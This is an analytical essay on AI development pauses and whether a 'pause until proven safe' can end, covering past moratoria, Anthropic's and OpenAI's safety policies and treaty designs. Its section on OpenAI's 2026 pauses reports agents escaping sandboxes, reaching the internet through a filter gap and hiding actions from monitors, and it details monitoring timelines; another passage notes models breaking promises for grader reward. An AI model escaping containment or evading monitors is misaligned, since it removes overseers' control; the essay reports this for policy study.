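Germany's 2011 nuclear moratorium had an end date and a safety review, in which the reactors did fairly well. Days after the accident at Fukushima, Chancellor Angela Merkel ordered the seven oldest reactors shut down for three months while experts reviewed all 17. The Reactor Safety Commission reported in May that German plants were better protected against floods and power cuts than Fukushima had been, though some of the older ones had little protection against a crashing aircraft.

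Merkel had also appointed an ethics commission, whose members included a cardinal and a sociologist. It recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade. On 30 June the Bundestag voted by 513 to 79 to close the eight reactors for good and the rest by 2022. The last three ran until April 2023 because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

Germany was already phasing out nuclear power under a 2002 law when the Fukushima accident happened, although Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives a few months earlier. The moratorium suspended that extension, and parliament then returned to roughly the earlier schedule. This makes the case weaker evidence for people who sometimes cite it because they fear that any AI pause would become permanent. Still, the technical experts had been asked whether the reactors were safe, and the politicians instead decided whether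 Germans wanted to live with the remaining risk.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures. The pause would end once Anthropic itself judged that it had the required safeguards.

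The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, numbered like the containment levels of biological laboratories. If a model passed a threshold, such as being able to help make biological weapons, the company had to apply the next level's safeguards. Anthropic (2026) explains that it defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later. It applied level 3 in May 2025, at what it calls reasonable cost, so the policy worked roughly as intended for that level.

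Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic gives three reasons. The thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests alone don't show that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

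The second reason is that governments had moved slowly and their interest had shifted to competition and growth. The third is that one company may be unable to provide the safeguards needed at higher levels. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which considers SL5, its highest standard for protecting a model from theft, "currently not possible". Anthropic acknowledges that it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels to be easy to reach, but says this would have undermined the policy's intent.

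Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, adds the argument that the danger to the public depends on all developers together. The old policy promised to bring the risk from Anthropic's own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The new version argues that if a careful company stopped while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advanced, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic writes that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

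This is a serious argument against one company pausing alone, but it doesn't apply to a halt that binds every developer. It also favours the company that makes it. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, but rivals were already racing in 2023. A pause would help to address the complaint about slow studies, since a trial is out of date when it finishes only because developers have kept releasing better models in the meantime.

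The current policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold. For example, once AI systems could plausibly sabotage important work, their developer should argue strongly that they won't sabotage it in a way that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally judge these arguments. The company doesn't commit to following the recommendations unless other developers do too, although it has made some commitments that apply if it can be confident that competitors are doing the same.

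One of the thresholds shows how far Anthropic has got in making them measurable. It covers AI that can automate AI research, and a model passes if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold also counts as passed if AI research appears to be doubling the pace of progress. If a normal year brought a ninefold gain from computing power and better algorithms combined, doubling the pace would bring an 81-fold gain, because two years' progress would fit into one.

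In place of the promise to pause, Anthropic has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. It also publishes safety goals for itself and grades its own progress towards them. These measures give outsiders more information than the 2023 policy did, but they don't stop a training run.

### What the other companies promise

In Seoul, 16 companies, including Anthropic, promised to set risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Meta's 2025 framework provides for stopping development of a model that reaches a critical level of risk. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company would halt development of a model with "Critical" capabilities until it had specified good enough safeguards, which it could do by writing a standard.

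*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, whose old policy was still in force, with a median of 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing, and the frameworks often didn't make clear who had the final say. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. A framework that combined the best practice from each company would have scored 54%, so companies could have made stronger promises even then.

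The scores measure only what companies put in writing, and a company with a vague framework could still behave carefully. But outsiders can't tell whether a company has broken a promise to pause "as appropriate". California has since introduced fines of up to $1 million for companies that violate their own frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The fines also give companies a reason to promise less.

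### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's first halt followed the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) describes several separate stops. Straight after the incident, the company suspended research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided case by case which runs could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was to stay on hold until smaller runs had given "more evidence of alignment".

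By then OpenAI had a second reason for caution. On 7 August it had concluded that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached its Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI let training and tests of Astra continue if they met new security requirements, but many had to wait until engineers had moved them to better-protected systems.

OpenAI isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and from its other internal systems, extended its alignment training to more stages, and expanded its monitoring. Detectors now check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent could therefore keep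 working for about an hour after the problem is detected.

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that monitoring on this scale adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and that OpenAI has said it won't pass this added cost on to customers. It also reports that Anthropic itself saw no need to slow down. The monitors read a model's written reasoning, which doesn't always reflect its real aims. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the company knows about this risk and designs its training to reduce it.

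The new controls failed within five weeks. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in a network filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and about five days later it paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Its safety case for this kind of work had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The incident contradicted the first assumption.

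OpenAI said its pause would last until it had "validated that the gap is resolved and performed additional red-teaming of the system", meaning that it had attacked its own defences to look for further weaknesses (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). The company gave a looser condition in a statement quoted by Condon (*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026), saying that it would resume only when it was "confident" in its additional safeguards and that it expected to have to pause again in future.

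OpenAI met its condition quickly. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes agents that escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. One flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much of the web uses. The company fixed these flaws and resumed training without live internet access on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes this kind of containment as the safeguard for models still in research, with alignment tests and close monitoring once staff start to use them.

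OpenAI alone judged that this was enough. No regulator had ordered the pause, and President Trump had told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but three weeks after training resumed, they had still not verified the fixes. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company.

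The condition was also much narrower than anything campaigners want. It covered only the model's containment, and OpenAI could meet it without explaining why the agent had looked for a way out. Three days before training resumed, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It still described full safety cases as something to work towards.

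### Why some halts ended and others didn't

| Halt | What it stopped | Who could end it | Could anyone run the test during the halt? | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Two kinds of experiment | Scientists at Asilomar, then the NIH | Yes, on weakened bacteria | 7 to 23 months |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Certain experiments on three types of virus | The US government | There was no test, only a policy to write | 38 months |
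| Reactors in California | All new reactors | A state commission, after federal approval | Not in practice | 50 years so far |
| Sulphide mines in Wisconsin | All new sulphide mines | A state department | Yes, at mines elsewhere, over at least ten years | 20 years, until repeal |
| Heritable genome editing | All use in patients | Nobody in particular | Only in part | 11 years so far |
| Old reactors in Germany | Eight of 17 reactors | The government and parliament | Yes | Three months, then permanent |
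| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training, testing and tool use of its top models | OpenAI | Yes | About six days, after an earlier stop to one run |

The halts that ended targeted a few activities, and somebody had the power to lift them. Their conditions also required only work that people could do during the halt, such as breeding a weak bacterium, writing a policy or closing a gap in a network. By contrast, California's halt depended on work that the federal government had stopped doing, and the halt on heritable editing depends on decisive evidence that would have to come from the people it is meant to protect.

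Wisconsin and Germany are exceptions to the pattern. Both had a narrow hazard, a judge and a test that could in principle be passed. But no mine ever passed Wisconsin's test, and the judge in Germany said no for reasons outside the test. A narrow condition with a judge may make it possible to end a halt, but the people with the power to end it must also want to.

That suggests the halts were short because the scientists at Asilomar and the managers at OpenAI wanted to get back to work and were judging their own precautions. The best evidence against this is that the residents of Cambridge approved the experiments within seven months, though most had nothing to gain from them. Nobody has asked a comparable group to review OpenAI's decision.

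These cases are also few and hand-picked. Two of the six older halts in the table ended because somebody met the stated condition. If the six were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of such halts that end this way would be about 4% to 78%. They are far from random, because people remember the halts that became famous successes or long quarrels. Engineers and inspectors routinely stop and restart dangerous machines without anybody calling it a moratorium. For example, the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes and cleared it to fly again 20 months later, once Boeing had changed its software and the regulator had tested the result. Other cases could point the other way. The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling and planned to review the decision by 1990. Its scientists later worked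 out how to set catches that whale populations could sustain, but lifting the suspension takes three-quarters of the votes, and it is still in force.

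## Does the condition amount to a permanent ban?

Critics of a pause until proven safe often describe it as a permanent ban under another name. Their argument has three steps:

1. Nobody can prove that a frontier AI system is safe.
2. The halt lasts until somebody proves it.
3. So the halt never ends.

The conclusion follows from the first two steps, so anyone who disagrees has to reject one of them. Critics expect the halt to be permanent for different reasons. Some think nobody could meet the condition even in principle. Others think researchers could meet it, but only with evidence that the halt would prevent them from gathering. Still others expect the halt to continue even after the evidence is available, because politicians, voters and companies would have got used to it by then.

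### Permanent by logic

The argument works only if "prove" means the same thing in steps 1 and 2. Step 1 is most plausible when a proof is a mathematical derivation, since nobody can yet specify "does no serious harm" precisely enough to derive it. But most proposals require less than that in step 2. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a worldwide halt that would last until the field has "justified confidence" that progress can resume without catastrophic risk. Engineers have justified confidence in bridges without deriving it from axioms. The Statement on Superintelligence requires scientific consensus.

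PauseAI asks for provable safety on some of its web pages. For general-purpose systems, that is currently close to a permanent ban, although the known impossibility theorems do not rule out proofs about particular systems. The Sanders and Casar bill would explicitly ban superintelligence permanently, so the critics are right about that bill.

A permanent rule can still allow development. Since 1938, American drug makers have had to show that their new drugs are safe, and the FDA still approves new drugs. An AI agency could likewise keep the burden of proof on developers permanently and let them train models that met the standard.

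Many supporters of a pause also say that a permanent ban would be right if nobody can ever show that superintelligence is safe. Kat Woods, a campaigner who appeared on the podcast Clearer Thinking, wants people to wait until "we know how to do it safely" rather than never build it.

This is a good reply when the missing proof is a sign of danger, as it would be if a company couldn't explain why its agents kept breaking out. It is weaker when the methods of proof are at fault, since they can fail to show that a safe system is safe, as the crude bound on the two-unit network did. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, warns that very high standards for lifting a halt, such as formal proof or near-total consensus, can lead people astray because other dangers continue while they wait. He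 objects to the standard even though he supports restraint lasting several years.

### Barnett's forecast

Matthew Barnett, then at the research group Epoch AI, published the fullest version of the critics' case in September 2023. (He has since co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work.) He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose an indefinite pause, which he defined as legal restrictions with no fixed end date that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, compared with a world without them. He defined advanced AI as systems that could do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 an hour.

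An indefinite pause in this sense need not be permanent. A delay that ended after 11 years would count, provided nobody had fixed the end in advance. Barnett discussed the possibility that humanity would never build advanced AI as a separate risk, which he didn't find particularly plausible. The forecast is hard to check, because nobody can observe when AI would have arrived without the restrictions.

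He saw three ways this could happen. Governments could ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning. They could extend a temporary halt, as Germany did after Fukushima. Or they could set rules so strict that hardly anybody could comply, which he thought had happened to American nuclear power. The nuclear examples support his case less well than he suggested, because Germany was already phasing out its reactors before Fukushima and American utilities had financial reasons to stop ordering new ones.

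Barnett expected a temporary halt to become indefinite by default. He wrote that the main fear about advanced AI is that a system will hide its intentions even under close examination. Without a breakthrough in interpretability, no company could prove that its system wasn't doing this. He didn't think anyone would meet that standard in six months, and doubted that anyone would in decades, or perhaps even centuries. Meanwhile, better chips and methods would accumulate, and people would grow more afraid of what might happen when the halt ended.

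Barnett thought this would be a bad outcome partly because he considered an AI catastrophe unlikely, in part because GPT-4 seemed to understand human morality about as well as an ordinary adult. Newer models understand it too, but in experiments by Højmark and colleagues, copies of o3 still broke promises when they expected a grader to reward that. Barnett also wrote that if a catastrophe were clearly imminent, he would regard even a global police state as the lesser evil. Much of his disagreement with PauseAI is therefore about how dangerous AI is, and evidence about current models could narrow or widen it.

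### What it would take to hold a halt for decades

Barnett mentioned a police state because he thought a halt could hardly last decades without one. He compared the problem to tax havens. Most governments would gain if every country charged a reasonable minimum tax, but a country that charges less attracts the others' capital, so tax havens persist. A country that built advanced AI while everyone else waited would gain far more than a tax haven does. Stopping every country from trying would probably require something like a world government, and creating one might take a war.

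Breaking a pause also gets cheaper every year. Barnett used Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power to conclude that developers should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP. (A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second performs about that many in 30 years.) In 2023 that much computation cost about $1 million. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted sets its ceiling at exactly 10^24 FLOP.

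Barnett used two trends to show how quickly the price could fall further. The price of computation has halved every two to three years, and in one study of image recognition, the computation needed for a given performance halved about every nine months. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, the two trends together halve the cost of training about every seven months. Once somebody could train a human-level system for $1 million, these trends would cut the cost to about $1,000 in less than six years. A halt would slow both trends, but governments would have to monitor researchers' ideas as well as their chips to stop them.

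In November 2026 Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, made the same objection. Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel* that he said enforcing a ban on AI training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". He was answering Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who had called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. Hendrycks would exempt narrow models such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and would let companies keep selling access to their existing models.

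Whether Hodak is right depends on how long the pause lasts. Carlsmith says chips are fairly easy to monitor, because only a handful of companies make them and large data centres need a lot of power. He thinks a large coalition of countries could be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building a system that could end the world. Algorithms are much harder to monitor. By one estimate that he cites, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. Carlsmith finds the surveillance needed to rule out such projects "extremely scary in itself", and he doubts that a halt could hold for decades.

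But a halt that is so hard to enforce is unlikely to be permanent. Barnett wrote that this difficulty makes an indefinite pause either less feasible or more harmful to attempt. If there is a 5% chance each year that a halt collapses or that governments end it, it has less than an 8% chance of lasting 50 years. For a halt to have an even chance of lasting a century, its yearly chance of ending would have to be below about 0.7%. A world police state might keep the chance that low, but one of Barnett's readers replied that people and governments would almost certainly rather give up the pause than live in one.

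### "Pause to do what?"

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has asked of a pause, "Pause to do what?" If the worst dangers appear only in models more capable than today's, researchers can't study them until somebody trains such a model, which the halt forbids. The condition might then be impossible to meet while the halt lasts, even if it could be met in principle.

The early history of alignment research gives this worry some support. Before large language models, researchers had nothing like a general-purpose system to experiment on, so they worked mainly on theory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which led much of that work, has since conceded that its efforts failed. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made a similar point about the 2023 letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He thinks a pause made little sense then because the models couldn't act coherently as agents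 and weren't capable of much deception. He wrote that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria".

He thinks that is no longer true. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He writes that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk, even if it gave researchers only an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities. Amodei opposes a pause, but he has answered Patel's question fairly completely. Hendrycks adds that companies could use the time to make models more reliable, close backdoors and help patch critical infrastructure.

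Research on existing models can therefore continue during a pause and could be very useful. It may still not be enough to end the pause, because lessons from today's models may not hold for much more capable ones. PauseAI writes on its page about what might go wrong that a full pause without exceptions would probably not produce enough progress on alignment, and that somebody careless would eventually build a dangerous system anyway. For this reason, it wants an agency that can approve particular training runs.

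That answer risks being circular. The agency may approve a run only if it can assure the system's safety, but researchers want the run because they don't yet know how to do that. The agency could avoid this problem by requiring different assurances at different stages. For an experiment in a sealed laboratory, it would need to know that the model couldn't get out, and it could wait to assess how the model would behave in the world until somebody wanted to release it. The biologists at Asilomar did something similar when they allowed riskier experiments only with stronger containment. Containment is harder with AI, as OpenAI found in September 2026 when its own agents discovered new routes out of supposedly isolated systems.

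The agency could also keep each step small. Suppose a halt caps training runs at 10^27 FLOP and researchers mainly fear systems trained with 1,000 times as much computation. (Both numbers are invented.) If each approved run may use three times as much computation as the last, developers need seven runs to reach that level. With a year and a half to study each model, that takes about ten years. Tenfold steps would need only three runs, but each new model would be less like the one researchers had just examined.

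Carlsmith would like a halt to work more like a scaling policy, with a decision at each new level of capability, than like a single pause that ends once somebody has solved alignment. He calls stopping development "red-lighting" and approving the next step "green-lighting", and he thinks many plans for a halt neglect green-lighting. He thinks the most valuable use of the time would be alignment research on real AI systems, much of it done by AI. His main worry about international plans is that they could concentrate power. If the only way to learn whether superintelligence is safe is to build it, somebody has to be allowed to build it, and authorising only one builder would be closer to creating a monopoly than to banning development.

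Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), would rather not depend on larger models at all. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, a page from the book's online supplement, answers no. They expect that research will eventually produce cheaper ways of building AI, or that somebody will get round the ban. They also think the regime *shouldn't* last for ever, because they want humanity's descendants to explore the stars and become whatever they wish to be. They don't put much faith in studying existing models either, because they expect people to learn how to build AI more efficiently long before they understand it well enough to align it.

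Their preferred way out is to use biotechnology to make people much more intelligent, so that future researchers could get superintelligence right on the first attempt. This needs no dangerous training runs, but it is slow. If it relied on editing embryos, it would first have to get past the 11-year halt on heritable genome editing. The children would then need a couple of decades to grow up and train as scientists. Carlsmith adds that even these researchers might eventually have to experiment on real AI systems, which would bring back the problem of approving them.

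The condition for lifting a halt can't be met if the halt forbids every larger training run and also requires evidence about larger systems. PauseAI's plan, as written, avoids this, but it would have the same problem if its agency required the same guarantee for a sealed experiment as for a product.

### The overhang

Even if researchers could end a halt safely, doing so might get harder the longer it lasted. Unused hardware and methods would build up in the meantime (an "overhang"), and developers could use them all at once when the halt ended.

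PauseAI's page quotes a critic, Nora Belrose, who points out that the computing power a given sum buys doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued through a halt, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. Better algorithms would multiply these gains by a further factor of three each year, according to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. A halt would probably slow algorithmic progress, because researchers test new methods by training models with them, so the last column of the table assumes that algorithms improve at half that speed.

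| Length of halt | Gain from hardware alone | Hardware and algorithms at full speed | Hardware, with algorithms at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.7 times | 16 times | 5 times |
| 5 years | 4 times | About 970 times | About 62 times |
| 10 years | 16 times | About 940,000 times | About 3,900 times |

These are simple extrapolations, and nobody should take the ten-year figures literally. But they show why a ban that covered only large training runs could be worse than it looks. Holden Karnofsky's 2023 essay *We're Not Ready* warned that such a ban could lead to progress "much faster than the default" and a more intense international race. The ban might also end for bad reasons, such as a loophole or a feeling that its supporters had raised a false alarm.

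PauseAI replies that it would also pause work on better chips and, as far as possible, on better algorithms, which would keep the overhang smaller. It also says that nobody should press the "play" button, whatever the hardware, until people know how to build safe AI. This second reply makes the permanent-ban problem worse. If a 3,900-fold jump follows a ten-year halt, the evidence for ending the halt has to cover a system far beyond anything researchers have seen, so every year of waiting raises the standard the evidence must meet.

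Raising the limit gradually would avoid that jump. Suppose an agency faces the 3,900-fold backlog and lets developers triple the computation they use each year, counting gains from better algorithms as extra computation. If chips and algorithms stopped improving, developers would use up the backlog in about seven and a half years. If both kept improving as in the last column, it would take about 30. The halt would have ended in the ordinary sense long before then, because developers would be training more capable models every year, though progressing more slowly than they could. The overhang is therefore a strong argument against ending a halt overnight, but a fairly weak argument that a halt can never end.

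### Would anybody want to restart?

Even if the evidence arrives and the agency has a way to release the backlog slowly, somebody still has to want to end the halt. In the 2025 poll for the Statement on Superintelligence, 30% of Americans said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, so a government that ended a halt would face opposition whatever the evidence. People who had kept their jobs because of the halt might also oppose ending it. Some AI companies might not be in a hurry either. If they could keep selling existing models, as Hendrycks suggests, the company with the best one would not have to compete with a better model during the halt.

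A vague condition makes it easier for such groups to prolong a halt. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected to the Statement when it came out because he thought nobody could turn it into policy. The Statement names no body to decide when scientists agree, so anyone who favors the prohibition can point to a few scientists who disagree.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, expects a different obstacle. This pseudonymous writer thinks that two forces drive AI forward, steady improvement in chips and a huge flow of investment. The investment depends on momentum, and markets take fright easily, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter", meaning a long period in which money and interest drain away. Only the slow improvement in chips would then remain. Since the writer considers never developing superintelligence worse than even a moderate risk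 of extinction, the best time to go ahead is now.

Investors would plausibly leave during a halt, but it is less plausible that they would never return. Investment recovered after both of AI's well-known winters, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s. Those winters came after the technology had disappointed its buyers, whereas after a halt investors would already know that AI products sell, and companies might have been selling them throughout. Critics who expect investors to stay away also have less reason to fear an overhang, in which cheaper chips lead to explosive progress after a pause. If spending on the largest training runs fell 16-fold during a ten-year halt, that would cancel the whole gain from cheaper chips.

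Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, thinks the worry about a permanent ban is misplaced. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) says an extremely long halt is unlikely. She compares people who fear one to a man on fire who won't let anyone put him out in case he can never get warm again. If advanced AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, she argues, people in the future will remember that it is possible and can decide for themselves. Insisting on going ahead now means assuming that the present generation is much more capable of deciding than later ones. Grace also thinks the harm from regulating too much is minuscule compared with the harm from regulating too little.

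She is probably right about "for ever". The knowledge and the rewards for using it would survive, and a later government could lift a halt, though it couldn't reverse an extinction. Her argument is weaker for a halt of a few decades, during which most people alive today would miss out on whatever AI could have done for them. California has kept its ban on new reactors for 50 years, even though people there still know how reactors work. But Californians could get electricity from other sources, while advanced AI has no close substitute, so the pressure to resume AI development would probably be greater.

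Politics is therefore the most credible of the three routes to a very long halt, but it is more likely to lead to a delay of decades than to a permanent ban. It could also prolong a halt whose condition has nothing to do with proof. For example, Congress could leave the data-centre moratorium in S. 4214 in place for years without anyone asking whether AI is safe.

### Amodei's reversed default

Amodei starts from the opposite default, that development continues unless there is a reason to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds in brackets that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop".

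This default has the same weakness as the one he rejects. Nobody has proved that safe AI is impossible, and the attempts so far fall well short. If development continues until somebody proves this, the critics' own three-step argument implies that it will never stop. Supporters of a pause and Amodei agree about what to do if safety turns out to be impossible, but they disagree about what to do while nobody knows, which could be a long time.

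The company would also make the judgment itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

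Amodei wants more than a promise to stop. He proposes laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside each company with roughly an employee's access. The government could block the training or release of a model that presented an unacceptable risk. He also wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily.

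*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomes most of this and estimates the delay it would cause. Under the group's model, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five. A 14-day wait, applied throughout, would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. Anthropic has also delayed one large training run by six weeks, which amounts to a delay of two or three days under the model. The group warns that these numbers are very uncertain. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) is more critical of the 14-day wait. Häggström had compared the September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through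 thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but now thinks the lower speed should have been 85.

Lifland's group disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long safety will take. It doesn't think researchers will know with high confidence how to align superintelligence within a year or two, and it expects that making the risk very small would take many years. That is much longer than the American lead over China, so the United States would need an international agreement. The group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

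The pause in this plan could end without proof that AI is safe, because China could end it by refusing to join. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a smaller version in which a single company would stop its own work on more capable models, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if its rivals didn't follow. Such pauses are not permanent bans, though they might be too short to help. The plan could become a permanent ban only if the negotiations succeed. The halt would then last until people knew with high confidence how to build superintelligence safely, and governments would have to agree on what counted as high confidence.

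## How could a lifting condition be written, and who would judge it?

People who propose a halt usually say far more about what it would forbid than about how it would end. The most systematic attempt to fill that gap is Finke's paper on a treaty between the NATO states and China, which grades seven kinds of lifting condition by four criteria:

- accuracy: whether meeting the condition really means that the danger has fallen, even when companies and opponents try to bend it
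- verifiability: whether everyone can tell that somebody has met it
- sovereignty: whether a government that changes its mind can still get out
- precedent: whether earlier treaties have used something similar with success

Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, when that fear led them to accept international inspectors. Less frightened governments would care more about being able to withdraw.

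| Kind of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| One state may leave after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No harmful AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
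| The parties agree on a condition later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

(In the text of the paper, Finke calls the precedent for having no condition low rather than medium.)

Some of these grades look generous. One tracker that Finke cites counted 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. If the halt ended only after a year without incidents, any hacker could prolong it by causing one. A year without incidents under restrictions would also be weak evidence of what would happen without them. A global project has a similar problem, because a state whose membership the treaty required could prolong the halt by not joining.

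Only preparedness, by which Finke means safety research together with society's ability to cope, gets a high grade for accuracy. Finke sketches several tests for it. In one, paid testers would try to make a capable model produce harmful output, and the model would pass if they all failed. Finke describes a similar experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours and nobody found a method that worked on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. Anyone writing such a test into a treaty would have to specify who may attack the model and for how long.

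### Five years to agree on a condition

A lifting condition for AI would be new, because the eight treaties in Finke's survey mainly set out how a single state can leave. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that way in 2002, and North Korea says it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many members don't accept that it has. Finke's closest model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members promised research but set no binding limits until the Montreal Protocol two years later. Finke would reverse the order by setting limits on AI first and the condition for lifting them later.

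The proposed treaty would run for five years. During that time, a new organisation would draft conditions for relaxing the restrictions, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. The conditions would take effect only if the parties accepted them. If the parties had not agreed after five years, they could agree to extend the treaty by two years, or terminate it. A state could withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events.

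So Finke recommends the one kind of condition that has no grade for accuracy, the paper's most important criterion. This is defensible because nobody can yet write an accurate condition, and five years of research under a halt might help. But the plan has a serious weakness if the parties disagree. If they can't agree on the conditions, they have to agree on the extension, so a government that wants the treaty to end only has to stall.

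NATO's 32 members and China make 33 parties. If each had a 98% chance of accepting a given text, independently of the others, all 33 would accept it only about half the time. Governments that wanted to keep the limits might then accept a weak condition, because the alternative would be no limits. Finke suggests that agreement among a chosen subset of the parties could be enough, so fewer parties could veto the text.

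The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a better rule for this situation. It required its members to decide by majority, after 25 years, whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. In 1995 they made it permanent. No single government could end the treaty by refusing to agree. The result also shows that a temporary restriction can become permanent without anyone meeting a condition.

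Finke also accepts that AI would keep improving under a cap on computing power alone. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, after five years a developer could do with the permitted computation what would have taken 243 times as much at the start. Even if algorithms improved more slowly, somebody might train the kind of model the parties had wanted to prevent while they were still negotiating the condition.

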